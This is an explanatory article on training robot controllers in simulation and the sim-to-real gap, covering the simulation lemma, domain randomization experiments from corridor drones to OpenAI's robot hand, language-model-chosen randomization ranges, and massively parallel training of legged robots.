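# Simulation-trained robots and the sim-to-real gap: early gains, where they stalled, and how researchers narrowed the gap

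## Training a robot in simulation, and what the gap is

In simulation training, a robot's controller learns in software that models the robot and its surroundings. Once the controller performs well there, engineers copy it onto a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. The method has produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground, drones that beat human champions at racing, and robot hands that manipulate objects. Many other skills worked in simulation but failed on hardware because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the real world. No simulator reproduces the world exactly, and a controller trained only in simulation adapts to the simulator's errors.

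### Policies, time steps and practice

Training changes a robot's policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with constants, called weights, that training adjusts. A walking robot's policy might take in joint angles and body tilt and output a target position for every joint, fifty times a second.

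The simulator computes how things would move and what the robot would sense after each action, in small time steps. *Simulation*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used physics engine MuJoCo, describes each step as two operations. The engine first uses the current positions, velocities and motor commands to calculate the forces, including contact forces, and the resulting accelerations. A numerical integrator then uses the accelerations to update the positions and velocities.

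A simulator makes some error even when every physical constant is right, because it advances time in steps. Suppose a block slides over a table at 2.21 metres per second, with a friction coefficient (the ratio of friction force to weight) of 0.5. Friction slows it by 0.5 × 9.81, or about 4.9 metres per second every second. With a 10-millisecond time step, the simulator reduces the speed by 4.9 centimetres per second at each step and moves the block, by about 2.2 centimetres in the first step, until the speed reaches zero. A real block would stop after 50 centimetres. The simplest integrator, which holds the speed constant within each step, gives 51.1 centimetres. A 1-millisecond step reduces this to 50.1 centimetres but takes ten times as much computation.

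Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. Engineers write a reward, a number the simulator computes at every step, such as the distance covered minus a penalty for falling. The policy takes slightly random actions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a higher total reward become more likely. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, such as 0.99.

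Deep networks need a great deal of this practice. A reward shows whether an attempt went well, but not which of several hundred actions made the difference, so the algorithm has to average over many attempts while adjusting a very large number of weights. Many popular algorithms also discard each batch of experience after a few updates, because an older version of the policy produced it. A robot running an untrained policy mostly falls over. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da et al., 2025) gives the scarcity of real data and the severe consequences of harmful actions as the reasons this kind of learning stays mostly in simulators.

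Simulators that run on graphics processors can handle thousands of robots at once. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 simulated robots gather as much experience in an hour as one robot would in five and a half months of nonstop operation. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, running the physics and the learning on the same processor made it possible to teach a four-legged robot to walk in minutes.

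### An old worry

Roboticists distrusted simulators long before they began training deep networks in them. In a 1992 paper on artificial life and real robots, Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. He pointed out that real sensors return at best a fuzzy approximation of what they seem to measure, and often something else entirely.

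Three years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this worry in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. Their robot was the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved and fitted a simulator to the measurements. Then they used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new controllers from the better-scoring old ones, to evolve small neural networks for avoiding obstacles and for approaching a lamp. Some networks evolved with no random noise on sensors and motors, some with as much noise as the real robot showed, and some with double that.

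After copying the networks to the real Khepera, the three researchers graded by eye, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulated one. For obstacle avoidance the average was 8.0 with realistic noise, 6.2 with none and 6.8 with double the realistic level. For light seeking it was 7.8, 5.6 and 5.4. The grades are subjective and each average covers only five networks, so the individual failures are more informative. Two of them show how networks evolved with too little or too much noise could rely on features of the simulation that the real robot lacked. One network, evolved without noise, circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real Khepera's turns varied, so it drifted off the circuit and, because the network was blind on one side, hit things. Another network, evolved with double noise, relied on random jolts to push its sensor readings over a threshold.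 The real robot had less noise, so the jolts were rare, and it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

An obstacle-avoidance run simulated about eleven hours of driving in some 40 minutes on a 1990s workstation. But Jakobi and colleagues cautioned that the Khepera robot was probably far easier to simulate than most, and they expected the approach to become less feasible rather quickly as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways.

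### Two gaps, and a block that slides too far

Roboticists use "sim-to-real gap" for more than one thing. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) uses it for the loss of performance on hardware, while others use it for the mismatch between simulation and the real world that causes the loss. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) give each its own name and formula.

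The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real one $\mathcal{M}_r$. It consists mainly of a dynamics part and a perception part:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

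Here *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* is an action, *T* is the rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state), and *O* is the rule that gives the sensor readings. *D* is any measure of the difference between two such predictions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over real-world situations.

The performance gap belongs to one particular policy $\pi$. Write $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ for the discounted total reward that the policy earns on average in environment $\mathcal{M}$. Then

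$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)|.$$

A robot can miss its target if the simulator's friction differs from the real world's. Suppose the robot must push a block so that the block slides 0.5 metres after release. The block stops when friction has used up its energy of motion, so $v^2 = 2\mu g d$, where *v* is the speed at release, $\mu$ the friction coefficient, *g* gravity and *d* the distance; the University of Illinois' *Physics 101* derives the same relation for a block on a table. In a simulator with friction 0.5, the policy learns to release the block at 2.21 metres per second. If the real table has friction 0.4, the same push carries the block 0.625 metres, 12.5 centimetres too far.

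In each 10-millisecond step, the simulator slows the block by 4.9 centimetres per second, while the real table slows it by 3.9. These small errors add up to the miss over about fifty steps.

The policy can correct for the table's lower friction if it can sense how the block moves during the push. If the block weighs one kilogram and the hand pushes with 10 newtons, the block accelerates at 5.1 metres per second squared at the simulator's friction of 0.5, and at 6.1 at the table's friction of 0.4. A tenth of a second into the push, the block is moving at 0.61 metres per second on the table, compared with 0.51 in simulation. A policy that has learned to use this difference releases the block at 1.98 metres per second, and it stops on the mark. This reduces the performance gap to zero, but the reality gap hasn't changed because the simulator's friction is still wrong.

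Feedback does not correct every mismatch, because the policy still interprets its sensor readings according to what it learned in simulation. Suppose friction really is 0.5 but the block weighs 0.9 kilograms instead of 1. The block again speeds up faster than expected, and a policy trained only on variation in friction will respond as if the table were slippery. It releases too early and the block stops after 39 centimetres. The policy without feedback would have been right here, since the distance a body slides from a given speed does not depend on its mass, as HyperPhysics' *Stopping Distance for Auto* notes for braking cars.

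If the task allows it, the hand can also make friction nearly irrelevant by staying behind the block and pushing it slowly to the mark. At a tenth of a metre per second, the block coasts about a millimetre after the hand stops, and that distance differs by a quarter of a millimetre between the two tables. Randomizing friction during training, which the next section covers, steers a network towards policies of these kinds.

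This is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact replica of the world is neither achievable nor necessary. The block example also shows a weakness in their stated goal of minimizing the performance gap. A robot that never touches the block scores equally badly in simulation and in the real world, so its performance gap is zero. The aim is a high real score, so a small gap helps only if the simulated score is high.

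More realistic simulation does not always help. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Truong and colleagues in which lower-fidelity simulation improved how well robots navigated real buildings.

### Four sources of error

A simulated practice session consists of the physics, the sensor readings, the robot's starting situations, and the test for success. Any of these can differ from reality, and *Physical AI* classifies the gap by which ones do.

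If a simulator gets the dynamics wrong, things move differently in simulation than in the real world. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests for a low-cost robot arm, includes the task of putting an object in a bin. GR00T N1.7, one of the policies tested, succeeded in nine of nine simulated episodes and three of nine real ones. Much of the trouble was that the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

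A perception error occurs when real sensors give different readings from simulated ones. Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, often return no reading on shiny or transparent surfaces, while a simple simulated camera returns a clean number. As a result, a policy may make a sensible movement in the wrong place.

Differences between the situations a robot meets in simulation and on hardware are easier to overlook. Many simulated tasks restart as soon as the robot lets an object slip, which saves computing time. The policy therefore never practises recovering from a slip, even though real robots also let objects slip.

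The objective is wrong when the simulator counts something as success that a person would not. For example, it may record a success when the robot pushes a plug to the correct depth, even though the plug would fall out of a real socket.

Engineers need to know which part of the training setup causes the gap, because better physics will not fix a wrong definition of success. They test the dynamics by replaying the same commands in the simulator and on the robot and comparing the movements. They test perception by comparing sensor readings from matching states. They find problems with the distribution of training conditions by sorting failures by object and starting position, and problems with the objective by checking whether the simulated successes would count as successes in the real task.

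The two formulas for the reality gap cover only dynamics and perception, so a simulator with perfect physics and cameras would have a gap of zero. Its policies could still perform much worse on hardware than in simulation if they were trained on the wrong situations or for the wrong goal. A policy can also perform as well on hardware as in simulation despite a large reality gap.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap differently, into observation, action, transition and reward. Its action category covers what happens between a command and its execution, such as a motor responding a few milliseconds late. *Physical AI* counts this under dynamics.

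### The simulation lemma

How much can a simulator's errors cost? There is a theorem on this, the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 for a different purpose, the study of how a learner should explore. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it with its constants. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the simulator's rewards. For the dynamics, take any state, add up the absolute differences between the simulated and the real probability of every possible next state, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest such sum. It is 0 for perfect dynamics and at most 2. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state *s*,

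$$|V^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s) - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where *V* is the discounted total reward from that state. The left side is the performance gap for one starting state.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears once for rewards because a reward error can occur at each of those steps. It appears squared for dynamics because a dynamics error can occur at each step and affect every step after it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the quantity is 100 and its square is 10,000.

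At this discount, the highest possible total is 100 and the dynamics term is 4,950 times $\epsilon_T$. If a simulator misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, and the lemma bounds the difference between the simulated and real totals at 99 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee. A policy that acts fifty times a second takes those hundred steps in two seconds. Lowering the bound to 5 points would require an $\epsilon_T$ of about 0.001.

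Part of this is slack in the proof. The standard argument lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr keep track of how much remains and arrive at

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which nobody can improve, since they also construct a case that reaches it. In robot terms, the case is a machine that earns 1 for every step it stays upright. In one world it never falls. In the other it falls with a probability of one per cent per step and never gets up. The totals are 100 and about 50, a gap of 50 where the older formula allowed 99. That is better, and still useless as a safety certificate.

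The lemma is also less useful for physics engines, because it measures error as misplaced probability, however close the prediction was. If the simulator predicts with certainty that the block will be moving at 2.17 metres per second, and in reality it will certainly be moving at 2.18, the two predictions share no probability and $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2. Even the improved bound then allows a gap of 99 out of 100. Other bounds avoid this by assuming that nearby states lead to nearby states, but that assumption fails for a robot's foot, which either touches the ground or does not.

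Some studies that train policies inside learned simulators run the simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the squared term as the reason.

But the lemma describes the worst case, and the worst case above depends on a robot that cannot get up. If a policy gets the robot back on its feet after ten steps on average, and the simulator's error stays the same, the totals become 100 and 92. The one per cent error that halved the score now lowers it by about a twelfth.

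## Domain randomization: training across many simulators

An engineer who cannot measure a table's friction exactly can usually estimate that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With domain randomization, the policy trains in thousands of simulators, each with a different friction value in that range. Masses, motor strength, delays, lighting and camera position can vary in the same way. If the simulators differ enough, the real world may fall within the range of conditions the policy has trained on.

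Write $\xi$ for all the settings of one simulator and $\rho$ for the distribution from which training draws them. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}(\xi)}(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(\xi)$ is the simulator with settings $\xi$, and $J$ is the discounted total reward, as before.

Engineers choose which simulator settings to vary and a range for each, often centred on a measured value. At the start of every practice attempt, the software draws a value for each setting. Friction and mass stay fixed until the attempt ends, while sensor noise and delays change from step to step. The policy does not receive the drawn values. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights using attempts from many variants together, so a trick that works at only one friction value earns little reward on average.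 The engineers then copy the policy to the robot, usually without any training on real data, an approach roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

### One push for every table, or a push that adapts

In the earlier example, a block has to slide 0.5 metres after release. Suppose the table's friction is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, the policy has to fix its release speed in advance, and the score is minus the square of the miss. The best average score comes from a release speed of about 2.15 metres per second, at which the block stops after 0.59, 0.47 or 0.39 metres. The block misses the target on all three tables, including the middle one, where a policy trained only at friction 0.5 would be perfect. Randomization reduces the root-mean-square miss over the three tables from 8.7 centimetres, for the policy trained only at 0.5, to 8.2 centimetres.

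Maximizing the average score can also mean failing on one variant. If the score is 1 for stopping within five centimetres of the mark and 0 otherwise, the best push is about 2.31 metres per second. It succeeds at frictions 0.5 and 0.6 but overshoots by 18 centimetres on the slippery table.

Randomization helps once the policy can sense the block. As before, the block's speed a tenth of a second into the push differs from table to table, and a policy that uses this speed to set its release speed hits the target every time. Training at a single friction doesn't teach the network to use this difference, because it never occurs.

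Randomized training can therefore produce two kinds of policy. A tolerant policy has one behaviour that is acceptable in every variant, such as staying behind the block and pushing it slowly to the mark. An adaptive policy infers from what has happened so far which variant it is in, and acts accordingly. Adapting often takes memory. If the block's mass varies as well as the friction, a single speed reading is ambiguous, since a heavy block and a rough table both cause a slow start. The policy could work out the mass by pushing with 8 newtons for a moment and then with 12, because the change in acceleration depends only on the mass. To do so, it has to compare readings from two different moments. Recurrent networks can do this because they carry a running summary of earlier readings from step to step.

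Aljalbout and colleagues classify domain randomization as a method for tolerance and meta-learning as a method for adaptation. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a recurrent network trained on randomized simulators can learn to tolerate variation or adapt to it.

### Corridors, blocks and a puck

The early demonstrations randomized only what the camera recorded. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to fly along corridors with one ordinary camera, using no real images in training. They modelled a set of corridors and used nine for training, with randomly chosen wall textures, lights and furniture. The network divided each camera image into a 41-by-41 grid and estimated how well the drone would avoid obstacles if it flew towards each cell. The drone then flew towards the cell with the best estimate.

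In two university buildings, the real drone collided 6 times in 164 metres and 4 times in 55 metres. A comparison network, trained only to recognize a metre of free space ahead, collided 13 and 7 times over nearly the same distances. Both networks had trained on randomized images, so the flights show the value of reinforcement learning but not of randomization. Sadeghi and Levine tested randomization separately by having networks mark the free space in 620 real corridor images. The network trained on randomized images did better than one trained on the same simulated corridors with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than one trained on a realistic 3D scan of a corridor from one of the test buildings, which suggests that variety mattered more than realism.

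Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) sought more precision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, training a network to report where an object stood on a table. In the simulated images, every surface received a random plain colour, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism, and the lights, camera position and up to ten distracting objects changed from image to image. On 480 real webcam images, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot arm then used the network's estimates to pick the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts.

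Tobin and colleagues also tested parts of the randomization one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Without distracting objects in training, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference. Only the perception system was trained in simulation, and an ordinary motion planner moved the arm.

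Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the simulator's physics. In a task similar to the block example, a robot arm had to push a puck to within seven centimetres of a random target. They varied 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5), the table's height, sensor noise and the time between actions. They deliberately did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved visibly differently under the same commands.

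A recurrent policy succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 real pushes, close to its 91 per cent in simulation. A network without memory, trained on the same randomized simulators, managed 67 per cent of 12 pushes. One trained without randomization failed all 10. The benefit of randomization is clear, but chance could partly explain the advantage of memory, which rests on about 25 successes in 28 pushes against 8 in 12. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, the recurrent policy still succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

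Varying friction in training, the obvious physical unknown, mattered less than varying the time between actions or adding sensor noise. Success on the real robot fell to 48 per cent when friction was held constant, to 29 per cent when the time between actions was held constant, and to 25 per cent without sensor noise.

### A robot hand turns a block

The largest early test was *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI laboratory OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. Each attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 orientations in a row. The researchers first measured the real hand and centred many of the randomization ranges on those measurements. They varied surface friction by 30 per cent either way, masses by 50 per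 cent and the size of the block by 5 per cent. To cover effects that the simulator lacked, they added delays, slack in the motors, brief losses of the tracking markers, and small random forces on the block.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also withheld the readings of the hand's fingertip touch sensors from the policy. These readings depend on air pressure, temperature and other factors, and the team judged them too hard to simulate. The policy used tracked fingertip positions and the position of the block instead.

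They then trained policies with parts of the recipe missing and gave each one ten attempts on the real hand:

| Training | Median rotations in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomizations, policy with memory | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physics | 2 |
| No added delays, motor slack, marker losses or random forces | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |
| All randomizations, policy without memory | 3 to 3.5 |

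The ten attempts behind the figure of 13 ranged from 1 rotation to the full 50, so small differences in the table mean little, though the large ones are unlikely to be due to luck. Without randomization, policies with and without memory learned the task equally well in simulation, so memory helped only when the variants differed. After the network had handled a block for five simulated seconds, the researchers could use its internal memory to predict whether that variant's block was larger or smaller than average, and they were right 80 per cent of the time.

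Randomization required far more training. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience in a single simulator and about 100 years across the randomized ones. On OpenAI's cluster, this increased training time from an hour and a half to 50 hours. The policy also still performed better in simulation, where its median attempt reached the maximum of 50.

### The Rubik's cube, and the end of OpenAI's robotics

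OpenAI next used the same hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), existing software worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

Hand-chosen ranges had become a bottleneck, and Akkaya and colleagues replaced them with automatic domain randomization. The algorithm keeps a range for every setting and tests the policy at the range's edge. The edge moves outward if the policy performs well enough there and back if it performs badly. For the sliding block, training might start with friction between 0.45 and 0.55 and move the upper limit to 0.57 once the policy reliably hits the mark at 0.55. The simulators thus get harder only as fast as the policy improves. Engineers still have to decide which settings to include and what performance is good enough.

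The result also depended on better modelling. Akkaya and colleagues replayed the same commands on the real and simulated hands and found that the joints moved differently, partly because the simulated finger joints bent together in the wrong way. They added simulated tendons and pulleys, fitted the model to the recordings, and reported a significant improvement, so automatic randomization started from a corrected simulator.

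OpenAI announced in October 2019 that the hand solved the cube in 20 per cent of attempts from the hardest scrambles, which take 26 turns to undo, and in 60 per cent of attempts from scrambles that take 15. These trials used a modified cube with internal sensors that measured the angles of its faces. A 20 per cent success rate is poor for a useful machine, but no robot hand trained only in simulation had done anything comparable.

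OpenAI ended its robotics research in October 2020, and the decision became public the following July. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, blamed a lack of data, saying the same learning methods advanced much faster in fields where data was plentiful. The company added that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were bringing faster progress. The team could generate unlimited practice in simulation, but its 2018 hand results show how little of that practice carried over to a new object. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the block with an eight-sided prism and trained further, the physical hand managed a median of 5 rotations. With a ball, it never managed more than a few.

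### When the method provably works

Domain randomization trains a policy to do well on average across many simulators, but the robot has to work in one particular world. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gave the first theoretical account of why a good average might be enough. It treats the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one of which exactly matches the real one, though nobody knows which. It assumes that the policy has memory, that all the worlds are equally likely in training, and that training finds the policy with the best average performance.

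They then measure how much that policy loses in the real world compared with the best policy anyone could have trained for that world:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

This measure compares the policy to one built with perfect knowledge of the real friction, mass and other physical properties. The performance gap instead compares one policy's scores in simulation and in the real world.

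Suppose there is a finite number *M* of possible worlds, and some policy can experiment for a while, identify its world, and then act as well as possible, losing at most *L* points in any world compared with the best policy for that world. Its losses across all the worlds add up to at most *ML*. The randomized policy has the best average, so its total loss is no larger. No loss can be negative, because no policy beats the best one in any world, so the randomized policy's loss in the real world is also at most *ML*. With three possible tables and an experimenting policy that loses at most 2 points on each, the randomized policy loses at most 6 on the real one. Chen and colleagues devote most of their mathematics to showing that an experimenting policy with a small *L* exists.

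For a task of *H* steps, they show that the loss grows no faster than $\log^3 H$ when there are finitely many worlds and any two of them differ noticeably in at least one situation. The three tables meet this condition because a tenth of a second of pushing is enough to tell them apart. When the worlds are harder to tell apart, or are infinitely many and vary smoothly, the loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$. Either way, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, because the policy loses performance to its experiments once and then benefits from them for the rest of the task.

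These results are useful mainly for long tasks. Ignoring the constants in the formulas, $\log^3 H$ is about 149 for a task of 200 steps, which is little reassurance when the largest possible loss is 200. They also depend on memory, because a policy that reacts only to the current reading cannot experiment and then use what it found.

Chen and colleagues also need to assume that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. They construct a case without this assumption in which the loss grows in proportion to *H*, the fastest it can grow. With the block, for instance, a test push to find out the friction may knock it off the table, and the robot then fails the whole task. The robot that could not get up, which made the simulation lemma's bound so loose, also cannot return to its earlier state.

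### Timid policies and missing physics

Wide ranges are more likely to include the real world, but they also make policies more cautious, or "conservative" as roboticists call it. When friction can be anything from 0.1 to 5, as in the puck experiment, no single flick works across the whole range. The safe behaviour is a slow push, which takes five seconds to cover half a metre, while a flick takes less than one. This caution hardly matters for tidying a table, but it matters a great deal in a race. Memory reduces the problem because an adaptive policy can narrow the range while it runs. Peng's recurrent policy kept its 89 per cent despite the wide friction range.

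A harder objection is that randomization can vary only what the simulator contains. Andrychowicz and colleagues had not modelled the screw holes in the surface of their robot hand, and the edge of a block sometimes caught in one and stuck. Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it, since the training corridors had no such doors. According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), randomizing the dynamics was not enough in a 2018 study of legged robots. The researchers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' guarantee did not apply in these cases because the real world was not in the set of simulators.

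Researchers usually add generic disturbances to make up for the missing physics. Random shoves don't reproduce the effect of a screw hole, but a policy that can recover from them may recover from other surprises too. The results from OpenAI's robotic hand support this up to a point, since training without the added delays, motor slack, marker losses and random forces cut the median from 13 rotations to 2.

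It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from missing physics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers on robot hands. One of them, on spinning a pen, claims that even extensive randomization cannot close the physics gap alone, but Abuelsamen notes that it reports no experiment to isolate that gap. Abuelsamen calls randomization the part of the usual recipe "with the least discipline" and found some support for this by comparing papers with their released code. In one case, the code varied joint noise over a range four times as wide as the paper stated. In another, the paper described a random disturbance force that was set to zero in the released settings.

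### Letting a model choose the ranges

Wide ranges can reduce performance and narrow ones may exclude real conditions, so it matters who or what sets the ranges, and how. Some methods fit them to recordings from the real robot, which is a way of correcting the simulator by measurement. In another approach, which Aljalbout and colleagues class as adversarial training, a second network learns to apply the disturbances that disrupt the policy most. This counters the tendency to neglect hard cases when training for average performance, but it may make the policy even more cautious.

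Since 2024, researchers have also used large language models to choose randomization ranges, reasoning that text contains a good deal of knowledge about how slippery or heavy things are. In DrEureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes the reward and proposes the ranges. The researchers include safety requirements in the prompt. For turning a cube in a robot hand, they asked for a speed of about 0.25 radians per second and a penalty for fingers that strayed from their starting pose. Abuelsamen found no code for this hand task in the project's public release, so outsiders cannot inspect the reward behind its results.

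*DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses images instead. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, compares a rendered scene with photographs of the real one and rates the rendering's realism from 1 to 10. A search algorithm then draws new settings near the ones that scored well. On its own, this search would settle on a single realistic scene and lose the benefit of variety, so the objective adds a bonus for keeping the distribution of settings spread out.

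Varying the weight on that bonus gave some of the most direct evidence on how wide the ranges should be. Across six real tasks, including stacking blocks, inserting a peg and pouring, the success rate was 71.6 per cent with no bonus, 74.1 with a small one, 78.2 and 76.8 with two intermediate ones, and 72.3 with a large one. Too little variety and too much both lowered the success rate, though by only a few points.

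*DexSim2Real* leads its best rival, Act3D, by 12.1 points, based on the 66.1 per cent given for Act3D in the results table. The paper's text gives Act3D 65.1 per cent, which would make the lead 13.1 points. Act3D also learned from 100 real demonstrations. The 65.1 per cent is the average for both DrEureka, the strongest rival that used no real training data, and RVT, another system trained on demonstrations.

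Even the lead over DrEureka is weak evidence about the ranges alone, because *DexSim2Real* also uses touch sensors and a staged training programme. Without touch, its average falls to 70.1 per cent. A cleaner test keeps the rest of the system and changes only the randomization method. Hand-set ranges scored 65.8 per cent, random numbers in place of the model's ratings scored 67.1, and active domain randomization, an older method that learns which variants are most informative to practise on, scored 69.3. Choosing ranges with the vision-language model therefore scored about 9 to 12 points higher than these alternatives in this system.

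It is less clear why the search helps with physics. Zeng and colleagues report that it cut the average error in friction, compared with measured values, from 0.35 to 0.08. But a still picture of a hand holding a cube looks much the same at friction 0.4 as at 0.6, so the ratings should carry little information about friction.

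## Why simulated walking transferred early

Two years after OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a block, a four-legged robot trained only in simulation trotted through mud, snow and running water without falling. Both projects used reinforcement learning in randomized simulators and ran the policy on hardware with no further training. Walking tolerates a simulator's errors better than handling objects does, mostly for reasons related to the ground.

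### A month of practice in twenty minutes

A robot can learn to walk without a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk by training on the physical robot. They needed an algorithm that required few trials and little tuning, because long trial and error can damage a legged robot.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, on one graphics card. Each copy took 24 steps, at 50 steps per simulated second, and then the algorithm updated the policy. After 1,500 updates, the total was

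$$4096 \times 24 \times 1500 \approx 147 \text{ million steps.}$$

At 50 steps a second, that is about 819 hours, or 34 days, of one robot walking nonstop. The run took less than 20 minutes, and each simulated robot walked for only 12 minutes. Training for flat ground alone took less than four minutes.

Adding robots eventually stops helping. If the amount of data per update stays the same, more robots means fewer steps for each one. With fewer than about 25 steps per robot, or half a second, the algorithm learned poorly because such a short stretch shows little of what an action leads to.

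Real robots could gather this much practice too. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, ran between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. Even at ten seconds per attempt, that comes to 93 days of robot time, nearly three times what Rudin's simulated robots gathered. Simulation's advantage was that the practice took minutes on one computer and broke nothing. Failure was also less of a problem for Levine's arms than it is for legged robots. Random movements already picked something up in 10 to 30 per cent of attempts, and an arm that missed could try again without help, whereas somebody has to pick up a legged robot when it falls.

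Fast training matters because the first policy is rarely good enough. Some of Rudin's early policies dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high, so the team adjusted the reward and trained again. At 20 minutes a run, an engineer can do that dozens of times a day. Rudin and colleagues put the training time of earlier learned controllers for rough ground at 12 hours for a blind robot and 120 hours for one with a map of the terrain.

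Plentiful simulated practice did not remove the gap, however. In simulation, Rudin's policy climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. The real ANYmal was less reliable, mainly at speed, because the terrain map it built from laser scans was poor. The team therefore capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second. They had added random noise to every simulated height reading, but real maps also have larger and more lasting errors, for example when the robot loses track of its position and the whole map shifts.

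### Teacher and student

A walking robot cannot directly sense how slippery the ground is or, without a camera, where the next step begins. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues wanted ANYmal to walk using only its joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures how the body turns and accelerates. When they used plain reinforcement learning, giving a network the recent history of these readings and only the reward to guide it, the network did not even learn to balance.

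The team therefore trained two policies, one after the other. The first, called the teacher, learned by reinforcement learning and received privileged information, meaning facts available in the simulator that the real robot cannot sense. These included the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any push on the body. One part of the teacher's network compressed these facts into a short list of numbers, $\bar{l}$, and another part combined $\bar{l}$ with the ordinary sensor readings to produce the action $\bar{a}$.

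The student received only the last two seconds of readings from the joints and the inertial sensor. From these it had to produce its own list $l$ and its own action $a$, and training adjusted its weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\bar{a}-a\|^2 + \|\bar{l}-l\|^2.$$

This is much easier than learning from a reward, because every step has a correct answer. It works only if the recent past contains enough information to reconstruct $\bar{l}$.

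During this stage the student controlled the simulated robot, and the teacher computed what it would have done in each situation. If the teacher had been in control, the student would have seen only good walking and learned nothing about recovering from its own stumbles. The simulator also kept adjusting the terrain, with a target success rate of 50 to 90 per cent for the policy. Lee and colleagues then copied the student to the real robot without changes.

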